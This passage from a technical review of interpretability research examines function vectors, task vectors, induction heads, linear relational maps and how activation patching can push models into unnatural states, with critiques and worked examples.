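Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect without selecting any heads. They ran the model on examples of a task followed by an irrelevant query, such as "Plum", and recorded the entire residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, which they called a task vector. Then they ran the model on a new query without examples and replaced the residual stream at the same layer and position with the task vector. Because the first query was irrelevant, the task vector can't contain the answer to the new one.

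Across 18 tasks and seven models, using the vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reach with examples. Without the vector, they reached only 10% to 20%.

These results are much better than the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues got from the average of the whole stream, although both groups tested GPT-J. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the stream, while Todd and colleagues added to it. Without examples, GPT-J tends to repeat the query, and overwriting may remove this tendency, which adding leaves in place. But Hendel and colleagues also used separate data to look for the best layer, and their tasks were different, so we can't be sure why their results were better.

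They then tested the model with examples of one task and a task vector for another. With examples of the past tense and a task vector for the "-ing" form, LLaMA 7B gave the "-ing" form for 95% of verbs. In two other conflicts, it followed the vector on 77% and 78% of queries. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the task vector and largely ignores the examples. But overwriting the stream halfway through also removes any information earlier layers had extracted from the examples, so the test only shows that later layers don't extract it again.

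Overwriting the whole stream also gives less information about which part of the model is responsible. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

### Removing function-vector heads and induction heads

The experiments so far restore or insert outputs, so they don't show whether a model needs the selected heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the damage from removing these heads with the damage from removing induction heads, an older explanation of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Mary Smith" and later "Mary", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Smith" next.

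Yin and Steinhardt gave every attention head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, two scores. The function-vector score is the head's average indirect effect. For the induction score, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly the head attended from each repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence. They classified the top 2% of heads on the first score as function-vector heads and the top 2% on the second as induction heads.

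Function-vector heads and induction heads had no members in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But their scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. Removing induction heads could therefore do damage because some of them also carry function vectors.

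To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt ran a second version of each ablation. When they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads and measured accuracy with ten examples on 19 tasks. They computed the function-vector scores on 26 other tasks.

With no heads spared, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones. When heads that belonged to both types were spared, the difference between induction heads and random heads mostly disappeared in models above 1 billion parameters, while removing function-vector heads remained harmful. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally. The results also held when head outputs were replaced with zeros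 or with the output of another random head.

This contradicts earlier work that treated induction heads as the main cause of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt trace the disagreement mostly to the choice of metric. The earlier work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrinks as models grow. Using earlier text to predict later text seems to be a different ability from inferring a task from examples.

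The comparison favours function-vector heads, however. Their score measures how much they help with few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens, so we should expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. Sparing the heads that belong to both groups increases this advantage, because it excludes from the induction group the heads with the largest measured effect on few-shot answers. The result is therefore less surprising than it looks, though it isn't true by definition, because removing heads and restoring them can lead to different conclusions.

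Sparing the 2% of heads that rank highest for induction also separates the groups only partly, because a function-vector head at the 93rd percentile isn't spared. Removing function-vector heads therefore still removes a good deal of induction behaviour.

*Induction heads seem to matter in small models.* In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer harmed in-context learning more than removing random heads did. Adding copying exercises to the training data made induction heads more active but didn't consistently improve few-shot accuracy. A high induction score therefore doesn't show how much a model depends on a head.

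Function-vector scores have a similar limitation. They show no clear trend with model size and are especially low in Llama 2, although removing the highest-scoring heads reduces performance more in larger models.

### How the two types of head develop

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards.

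Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations:

- Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn function vectors, which then replace it. This fits the order of events but doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.
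- Function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads out. But then function-vector heads without much induction behaviour should matter less, and removing them does substantial damage.

They favour the first explanation. Their suggested test is to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

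### Heads that work against the right answer

Choosing the heads with the largest positive effects leaves out any that make the right answer less likely. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for both kinds in three Pythia models. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B, and the model had to label a fifth pair. A hidden rule determined the labels, for example A if the numbers add up to more than 7.

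Wang selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer was large or depended on the example labels, then tested each head on pairs of prompts with different rules. Todd and colleagues selected heads differently, so the two sets may not be the same. Wang calls the heads that supported the right label writers and those that opposed it cancellers. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type.

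The two groups can hide each other's effects. In Pythia-410M, on one type of rule, removing the writers lowered the log-probability difference between the right and wrong labels by 0.25. Removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. A researcher who only ablated both groups together would conclude that they have no effect.

The models were poor at the task, though. Even without the cancellers, Pythia-410M scored only 61.4%, up from 54.6%, and guessing would give about 50% if the labels were balanced. A head's role also depends on the task. One group of cancellers for the number rules supported the right answer on antonyms but still opposed it on capitals.

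### Vectors for visual relations

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two models that process images as well as text. The images are artificial, and each shows six objects. The prompt names one object, and the model has to name the one above it, below it, to its left or to its right. For each relation, Fu and colleagues selected the ten heads with the largest average indirect effect and added up those heads' average outputs.

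They also fine-tuned each vector by gradient descent on 1,000 training examples, leaving the model unchanged. The table shows accuracy on images of objects they had not used before.

| Model | Four examples, no vector | Function vector | Fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 9.4% | 11% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

A random guess among the other five objects would be right 20% of the time, so the 23.3% is weak evidence that the original vector represents the relation.

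The 72.2% is impressive, but it doesn't show that attention heads normally produce such a vector. The fitted constant in optimal ablation has the same limitation. Fine-tuning from a random starting vector would show how much the heads' averages contributed to the result.

Fu and colleagues also combined vectors to represent diagonal relations such as "above and to the right". Using one example pair, they weighted each of the four basic vectors by the probability the model assigned to the right answer when that vector was used. With the weighted sum, Qwen3-VL reached 45.1% accuracy on new images, compared with 28.7% with four examples and no vector. For OpenFlamingo, the figures were 16.8% and 8.1%.

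### Where function vectors fail

The method doesn't work for every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples, even though the researchers selected heads separately for each task. In models where the method did work, effective vectors rarely came from tokens other than the colon just before an answer. A model may therefore form this kind of vector only when it is about to answer.

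It is also unclear what a task vector summarises. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that it is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector may work more like a condensed example than the name of a function.

Even in GPT-J, function vectors had little effect on four of the 18 tasks used to select the heads: finding synonyms, judging sentiment, changing a first letter to lower case and naming an athlete's sport. The vector for the sports task decodes to "basketball", "football" and "soccer", so it favours the right kind of answer, but it wasn't enough to make the model name the right sport.

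## Whether the vector contains the relation

A vector that produces right answers may do little more than favour the right kind of answer. If adding a fixed vector makes a model answer "Beijing" when given "China", the vector may contain one or more of four things.

| What the vector carries | Example for capitals | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| The relation itself | the pairs Poland–Warsaw, China–Beijing and so on | right answers even if the rest of the model has no information about capitals |
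| The class of answers | "a capital city, not a country" | an effect even in the last layers; wrong answers that are other capitals |
| The prompt's format | "one word after a colon" | traces of the original prompt in the answer, such as its language or punctuation |
| A signal that starts a later computation | "capital of" | an effect only if enough layers follow; possibly nonsense when decoded |

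A signal identifies the relation without containing any of its pairs, like the words "capital of" in a prompt. The claim that a vector encodes a relation may therefore mean either that the vector contains the pairs or only that it identifies the relation, as the relation's name does.

### Why a fixed vector can't choose between Warsaw and Beijing

Suppose that only the final matrix comes after the point where we add the vector. Let h(s) be the residual stream for subject s, o the fixed vector, and u_b the row of the final matrix for answer b. The new score of b is

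u_b · (h(s) + o) = u_b · h(s) + u_b · o

The last term doesn't contain s, so the vector changes the score of b by the same amount for every subject. It therefore changes Warsaw's lead over Beijing by the same amount for Poland as for China. The model gets both countries right only if Warsaw scores higher than Beijing for Poland and lower for China, so Warsaw's lead must already be larger for Poland before we add the vector.

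In the table, the vector adds 6 to both capitals and subtracts 2 from both countries.

| Score of | Poland, before | Poland, after | China, before | China, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Poland" | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| "China" | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| "Warsaw" | 5 | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| "Beijing" | 1 | 7 | 5 | 11 |

Before the change the model repeats the country, and afterwards it gives the right capital both times. Yet the vector encodes only "capital, not country". Warsaw leads Beijing by 4 for Poland and trails by 4 for China, both before and after. (This is a derivation with made-up scores, not a published finding about any model.)

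A vector recorded on a question about Poland may also raise the score of "Warsaw" more than the scores of other capitals, and a test on China may not reveal this. If the vector added 9 to "Warsaw" instead of 6, the scores for China would be 10 for "Warsaw" and 11 for "Beijing", so the model would still answer correctly. The answer becomes wrong only when the vector adds over 4 more to "Warsaw" than to "Beijing".

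The derivation also predicts a particular kind of error. If the stream for a country ranks a foreign city above the capital, a vector that raises all cities equally leaves that order unchanged, and the model outputs the foreign city. That would explain why Merullo and colleagues sometimes got Vienna for Armenia. One could check whether Vienna already ranked above Yerevan before the intervention.

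### What normalisation and later layers change

Because the final normalisation divides each stream by a different number, the scores no longer change by exactly the same amount for every subject. But for any one subject, the division scales all scores by the same positive factor, which doesn't change their order. In the example, the probabilities would differ and the answers would not. (GPT-2's layer norm also adds a fixed vector after dividing, so a different divisor could reverse the order of two answers that are very close.)

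Overwriting an output differs slightly from adding a vector. If o replaces a layer's own output m(s), the score of b changes by u_b · (o − m(s)), which depends on the subject. But that dependence comes only from what the researcher removed, so whatever still distinguishes Poland from China must be elsewhere in the stream. In the capitals experiment, the same vector replaced the feedforward outputs of all of the last six layers, so the preference for Beijing over other capitals must come from the stream before those layers or from their attention heads. Attention is a plausible source, because Lv and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small whose weights contain part of the map from countries to capitals.

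Later non-linear layers change the argument much more. Imagine a later neuron with the output

max(0, p + z − 1)

where p is 1 if the subject is Poland and 0 otherwise, and z is a coordinate of the stream that the inserted vector raises from 0 to 1. Without the vector, the neuron outputs 0 for every country. With it, the neuron outputs 1 for Poland alone, and its output weights then raise the score of "Warsaw" by 6. A similar neuron does the same for China and "Beijing". The same vector now changes the scores differently for each country, and the stream needs no earlier preference for either capital. But the pairs are in the weights of the two neurons, and the vector supplies only z.

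An output recorded on one question about Poland is unlikely to contain Beijing, although a non-linear layer could in principle extract country-capital pairs from a vector that listed them. So a fixed vector that works for new countries most likely carries a class of answers if it works at the end of the model, and a signal if it needs later layers. Function vectors look more like signals because they stop working about two thirds of the way through the model, but the vectors rebuilt from decoded words suggest that the class of answers accounts for much of the effect for capitals.

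### Linear maps that treat subjects differently

Hernandez and colleagues compared a fixed offset with a formula that can treat subjects differently. They took the state s at the subject's last token in a middle layer of GPT-J and tried to predict the final state, from which the model produces its answer:

- offset: s + b, where b is the average difference between the final state and s
- linear map: βWs + b, where W is a matrix

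They found W for a relation by calculating how the final state responds to tiny changes in s and averaging over eight examples. This W was too small, which they connect with layer norm, so they multiplied it by a constant β of 2.25. They measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the formula gives the same first token as the full model.

They tested 47 relations with over 10,000 facts, and kept only the facts that GPT-J gets right. The linear map had an average faithfulness of 0.59. Setting β to 0 leaves only b, so the formula gives the same answer for every subject. Faithfulness then fell to 0.17. The offset also did worse than the linear map on all four kinds of relation: facts, common sense, language and social bias.

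The poor result for the offset doesn't refute Merullo and colleagues. Hernandez and colleagues start at the subject's position, before attention has moved anything to the end of the prompt, while the output vector for capitals acts after information about the country has reached the end. The last step of a process could look like an offset even if the whole process isn't one.

A matrix also avoids the problem that offsets have with many-to-one relations. Adding the same vector to the states for Austria and Germany, s₁ and s₂, always preserves the difference between them. A matrix W can preserve that difference for capitals and remove it for official languages, since W(s₁ − s₂) can be zero even when s₁ and s₂ differ.

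An offset can still produce "German" for both countries if "German" already scores higher than the other languages in both residual streams. In that case, the vector only makes the model favour languages over countries, and the step that maps both countries to "German" has happened somewhere else.

### How much is already in the subject's state

The derivation implies that the information separating Warsaw from Beijing must either be in the stream beforehand or arise later. Two results from Hernandez and colleagues suggest that much of it is there early. In one, they calculated W and b from prompts with examples of the relation and applied the formula to subject states from prompts that contained only the subject. The formula worked about as well on these states. The state for "Poland" therefore seems to contain information about Warsaw before any question about capitals appears.

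They also tried to mislead GPT-J with prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and left the third statement for the model to complete. On 11,891 such prompts, the right answer was the model's top token only 2% of the time. When they applied the linear map to the state at the last mention of the subject, the right answer came first 54% of the time.

A formula may extract information from a state that the model doesn't use. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map to calculate how s would have to change to produce a different answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. They made that change and ran the rest of the model. On average across relations, the new answer became the top token in 81% of cases.

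For some relations, though, no linear formula works. The map reached a faithfulness of over 60% on almost half of the relations, but no method got above 6% on naming a company's CEO, even though GPT-J answered correctly for 69 companies. Faithfulness was lowest for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers to encode linearly at a single layer. A fixed offset is even less likely than a matrix to explain them.

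In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) used the inverted map to calculate a separate vector for each pair of relation and answer, such as "located in France". To make Llama-2-7b place Paris in Germany, they subtracted the vector for France from the states of "Paris" and added the one for Germany. Such edits made the new answer more probable than the old one 78% of the time, compared with 69% for directions from an ordinary linear classifier.

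Each of these vectors corresponds to one answer, so the researcher selects the answer by picking the vector. Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations, such as capitals, because each answer has only one subject, which leaves no unseen subject to test on.

### Function vectors change with the prompt's format

If a function vector works like the name of a relation, we would expect vectors for the same relation to be similar however the prompt puts the question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven relations:

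- word to its opposite
- word to a synonym
- word to its translation
- thing to its category, such as "apple" to "fruit"
- cause to effect, such as "rain" to "wet"
- verb to past tense
- noun to plural

Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total. The researchers built the vectors much as Todd and colleagues had, but measured the heads' effects in all three formats.

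Vectors for the same relation, such as opposites, were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Vectors for different relations, such as opposites and plurals, were nearly the same when they came from the same type of question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice questions asked for the chosen word instead of its letter.

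Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors mix the relation with the format, and the evidence for that is strong. They also argue that the vectors contain no relation part that is the same in every format and that a linear method could find. This doesn't follow from the cosines. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part f and a relation part r, and that all these parts are at right angles to each other. Two relations in the same format then have the cosine

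|f|² / (|f|² + |r|²)

If the format accounts for 90% of a vector's squared length and the relation for the other 10%, two vectors for the same relation in different formats would have a cosine of only 0.10, even if their relation parts were identical. Near-orthogonality shows that the format dominates the vectors, but they could still share a small relation part. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would be a better test.

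### Heads that group prompts by relation

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs don't depend on the format. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They gave the head a high score if its outputs were more similar for pairs with the same relation than for other pairs, whatever their formats. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

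These heads are in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the two rankings have almost no heads in common at the top. The last column gives the overlap expected if the rankings were unrelated.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared in the top 5 | Shared in the top 20 | Shared in the top 100 | Expected in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
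| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

In the top 100, the overlap is about three to seven times what chance would give. A head that helps the model do the task is therefore more likely than average to group prompts by relation. But the few heads with the largest effects on the answer aren't the ones that represent the relation most consistently, so looking for one kind will miss the other.

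### Steering with function vectors and concept vectors

To compare the two vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts. Each contained three examples of one relation, such as opposites, then two examples of translation from English into French, and then a new English word. Models usually continue with a French translation. The researchers multiplied a vector for the first relation by 10 or 15, depending on the model, added it at the last token, and measured whether the answer that fits the first relation became more likely.

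For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most from adding a vector for opposites.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31 and "dou" +27, the starts of French words for "sweet" | "sweet", +54 points |
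| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector reproduced the format of the prompts it was taken from. A vector from French prompts produced a French opposite, and one from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that comes before the answer letter. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts also favoured French translations, so this part of the vector seems to represent "another language" rather than French.

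Across the other relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Opiełka and colleagues used opposites to tune the strength and the number of heads, so the example above probably overstates how well both vectors work.

A further test helps to show whether the vector contains the relation or only favours a class of answers. The researchers took a concept vector from English prompts and added it while the model processed prompts that mixed Spanish opposites with translations from Spanish into English. This made the Spanish opposite more likely, such as "muerto" for "vivo", and not an English word. A vector that only favoured a set of English answers should not have had this effect. The vector seems to supply the relation "opposite", while the prompt determines the language.

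However, concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, whereas function vectors can make the model perform a task on such prompts. A concept vector seems only to strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the task and the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept heads may be a separate backup. They didn't test how the two kinds of head interact.

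### Patching from one format into another

The causal method might have missed the concept heads because it patched each head's average output into prompts of the same format. Opiełka and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 70B by patching a head's average output from one format into corrupted prompts in another.

| From | Into | Largest effect of a single head | Function-vector heads in the new top 5 | Concept heads in the new top 5 |
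|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Concept heads never appear, so the original result didn't come from patching within one format. But the last two rows are weak evidence, because effects of 0.01 and 0.02 are hardly large enough to show that any head is important. It is still unclear what makes the model answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

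The second row supports the idea that function vectors from different prompt formats share a small part. Patching in an average from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to an open question by 23 percentage points, although the whole vectors for the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Some of this gain may not depend on the particular relation, and patching in the average for a different relation would show how much.

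### Moving a relation into another prompt

In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) looked for the relation in the whole hidden state at the last position instead of in selected heads. Their prompts contained no examples and stated the relation in words, as in "Given banana, the color of this fruit is".

They first ran causal tracing twice on Mistral-7B, once with noise on the subject's tokens and once with noise on the relation's. Restoring a state at the last position had no effect in layers 0 to 3. In layers 4 to 15 it helped only when the relation was noisy, and from layer 16 on it helped in both cases. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject does.

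To test this, they copied states between prompts with different subjects and relations. For example, they could copy the last-position states in the first layer through a chosen end layer from a question about the capital of France into a question about the currency of China. For predicting the next token, this is the same as overwriting the residual stream once, at the end layer. The answer "Beijing" would mean that only the relation had moved, while "Paris" would mean that the subject had moved too.

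| Relation | New subject's answer, end layer 9–17 | Old subject's answer, end layer 9–17 | New subject's answer, end layer 18–32 | Old subject's answer, end layer 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 94.1% |
| Country to language | 85.5% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 97.5% |
| Athlete to sport | 82.3% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 88.3% |
| Product to company | 82.3% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 92.9% |

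The other six relations gave similar results. Because the copied state from the middle layers contains so little about France, later layers must get China from its own position in the prompt and find the capital there or afterwards. This fits the signal idea much better than the offset idea. It also explains why many-to-one relations such as athlete to sport work about as well as capitals. Later layers turn one subject's vector into another's, so the copied state doesn't have to.

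Wang and colleagues also inserted the states into ordinary questions, to make the model answer a question about Germany's currency with "Berlin". This worked 86.5% of the time for capitals and 79.5% for company CEOs, the relation that no linear formula captured in GPT-J. The models differ, but a signal could plausibly work where a linear map fails, because the model's non-linear layers still compute the answer from it. As a baseline, they left the states unchanged and added a sentence such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city". This worked only 15.8% of the time for capitals, which is suspiciously low for a chat model, so the comparison may be unfair.

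The copied states may contain only the class of answers and not the relation. For the capital of France, early decoding at layer 7 gave "city" and "cities" among the top tokens. Wang and colleagues count this as evidence of the relation, but "city" describes the answer. A better test would use two relations with the same class of answers, such as a country's capital and its largest city. For Australia, a copied state that contains only "city" shouldn't distinguish Canberra from Sydney.

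The separation between relation and subject also depends on the prompt. When the relation came before the subject, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", their effects appeared at layers much closer together. For past tenses and comparatives, the subject had an effect from the first layer, before the relation did. The method is therefore best suited to factual questions that name the subject before the relation.

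### One vector with opposite effects

*Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) examines a different kind of relation, whether two people in a prompt have the same colour. A prompt might state that Lina is red and Niko is blue, then ask about one of them. In GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, Shu isolated a component of the middle-layer state that depends on whether the colours match. Most of this component was the same whichever person the question was about, and its main direction carried over to new names.

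To test whether the direction matters, Shu replaced the component with a vector estimated from other names, then measured the logit of the right colour minus that of the wrong one. The table shows how much closer this difference came to its original value with the estimated vector than with two control vectors of the same length.

| Estimated vector compared with | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
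|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.0002 | 0.0053 | 0.0091 |
| Same vector, sign reversed | 0.0003 | 0.0075 | 0.0122 |

All six differences have confidence intervals above zero. The random vector rules out length alone as an explanation. The reversed vector was the worst of the three in every model, as we would expect if the direction is useful. But the effects are tiny, at most about a hundredth of a logit, so the component can hardly be the main reason these models choose the right colour.

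Shu also derives a limit related to the one for fixed vectors. If the model responds to the vector in the same way on every prompt, as with a linear readout, the vector can't affect which person's colour the model picks. The edit in this derivation adds the vector when the colours match and subtracts it when they differ, so it isn't a constant offset. But only prompts with different colours count towards the lead, and on those the edit always subtracts the vector. Any effect on the choice must therefore come from differences between prompts in how later computation responds.

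In Llama, most of the effect passed through later components. Shu held the outputs of selected late attention and feedforward layers at their normal values and measured how the lead responded to a small edit. The full response was −0.0074 per unit of the vector, of which only −0.0007 bypassed the selected layers. Paths through attention alone contributed −0.0127, and paths through both attention and feedforward layers offset about half of that. Holding the divisor of the final normalisation fixed made the response slightly larger but did not change its sign.

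In Qwen, adding the same vector at the same strength increased the lead by 0.0030 logits in prompts where the possible answers were "orange" and "purple", but reduced it by 0.0022 in prompts where they were "red" and "blue". In Llama, it increased the lead in both sets of prompts. The two sets differed in more than their answer words, so it isn't clear what reversed the effect in Qwen.

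## When the replacement puts the model in a state it never reaches

Replacing a component's output shows what the component normally does only if the rest of the model processes the altered state as it normally would. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fundamental assumption of the method and notes that researchers often don't test it, even though some experiments multiply values inside the model by up to 15. In an off-distribution state, which the model doesn't reach on ordinary inputs, later layers may respond in ways they never normally do. The model's answer may then change as the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use.

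### Averages and mismatched outputs

An average can break the assumption because it may lie where no single output does. A small network from Grant and colleagues shows how. Its state consists of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise.

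| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A prompt: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B prompt: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B prompt: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Average of the A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

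The average of the two A states gets the answer B, because it activates none of the units.

Grant and colleagues use the network to examine mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average states. Here, adding that difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), makes the network classify both B states as A. But for (0, 0, 1, 0), this works only by activating unit 3, which is inactive on all four ordinary states, so the result is no evidence of how the network normally recognises an A.

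An output from a real prompt can cause the same problem if it conflicts with the rest of the state. Suppose the answer depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and that h₁ and h₂ are equal on every ordinary prompt, so they cancel. One prompt gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. If we copy only h₂ from the second prompt into the first, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y becomes −1. It looks as if h₂ carries the answer, but normally h₃ and h₄ decide it. The value 3 is ordinary for h₂, but never occurs when h₁ is 1. (Li and Janson would call this spoofing.) Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

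### Why exchanging values leads outside the natural region

Combining parts of two ordinary states can produce a state the model never reaches, even if the parts don't exactly cancel. Suppose the model's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r around a centre c, so c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) are both ordinary. Taking the first coordinate from the former and the second from the latter gives c + (r, r), which is about 1.41r from c and so outside the disc.

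Grant and colleagues prove that almost every shape has this problem. If exchanging coordinates between states in the region never leads outside it, the region must contain every combination of its coordinates' values. We can build any such combination by starting from a state with the right first coordinate, copying in the second from a state that has it, then the third, and so on, without ever leaving the region. If the region also contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

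The same argument applies to whole outputs if we treat a component's output as one coordinate and the rest of the residual stream as another. Resampling is then guaranteed to stay inside the region only if every output of the component can occur with every state of the rest. A head that copies names usually fails this condition, because other parts of the stream also depend on the names in the prompt. The proof doesn't show how far outside the region a replacement falls, or whether this affects later layers.

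To see how common such departures are, Grant and colleagues compared altered and ordinary residual streams in Llama-based models under three methods:

- mean-difference patching
- replacing the stream with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a state from a small number of learned directions
- distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a part of the state that, when exchanged between prompts, changes the answer as the researcher predicts

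They measured the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the distance was larger than between two sets of ordinary states. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods. The comparison didn't include zero or mean ablation of single components.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some departures don't affect the model's later computation. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result. In GPT-2 small, a feedforward layer's second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes to its input along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. A departure may also have no effect if later layers use only the sign of a number and the replacement changes only its size.

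Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, such as unit 3 above, that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the answer. The result is then misleading as evidence that the model normally uses the vector, although the vector still works for steering the model.

A replacement can also seem to work on the prompts tested but cause errors on others. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third answer, C, and a number that represents the context. Ordinary inputs never get C while that number is below 1. After mean-difference patching, the first B state gets the intended answer A while the number is below 0.75, but it gets C when the number is higher. Ruling out such errors would require testing every context, which they call infeasible.

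They suggest moving an altered state back to the nearest point between ordinary states and checking whether the effect survives. The effect disappears in their network, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the nearest point is the average of the A states, and the network labels that average B anyway. So the effect would have disappeared even if the original patch had used an ordinary mechanism.

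### Training the intervention to stay close

Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to distributed alignment search, which involves training. For each exchange, they average ordinary states that have the properties the altered state should have, then add a training penalty for the altered state's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalties reduced divergence without reducing the success rate.

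A second version applies the penalty only to the part of the state that the search identifies as relevant. On artificial data, it lowered the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, with success above 99% in both cases. The directions it found also worked better on classes not used in the search.

The remedy penalises harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is smaller. The target is also an average, which the model may handle badly, as in the small network. Researchers can't add the penalty to zero, mean or resample ablation, because these methods don't involve a search.

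*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library that tries to separate the two kinds of divergence in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patched states that lie far from ordinary ones, and classifies them as harmless if their effect is small and harmful if it is large. But we would also expect a large effect when a patch changes something the model uses.

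### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already built a harmful patch in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The patch exchanges only the part of a state that lies along one direction. If v is a vector of length 1, and h and h′ are the states on two prompts, the patched state is

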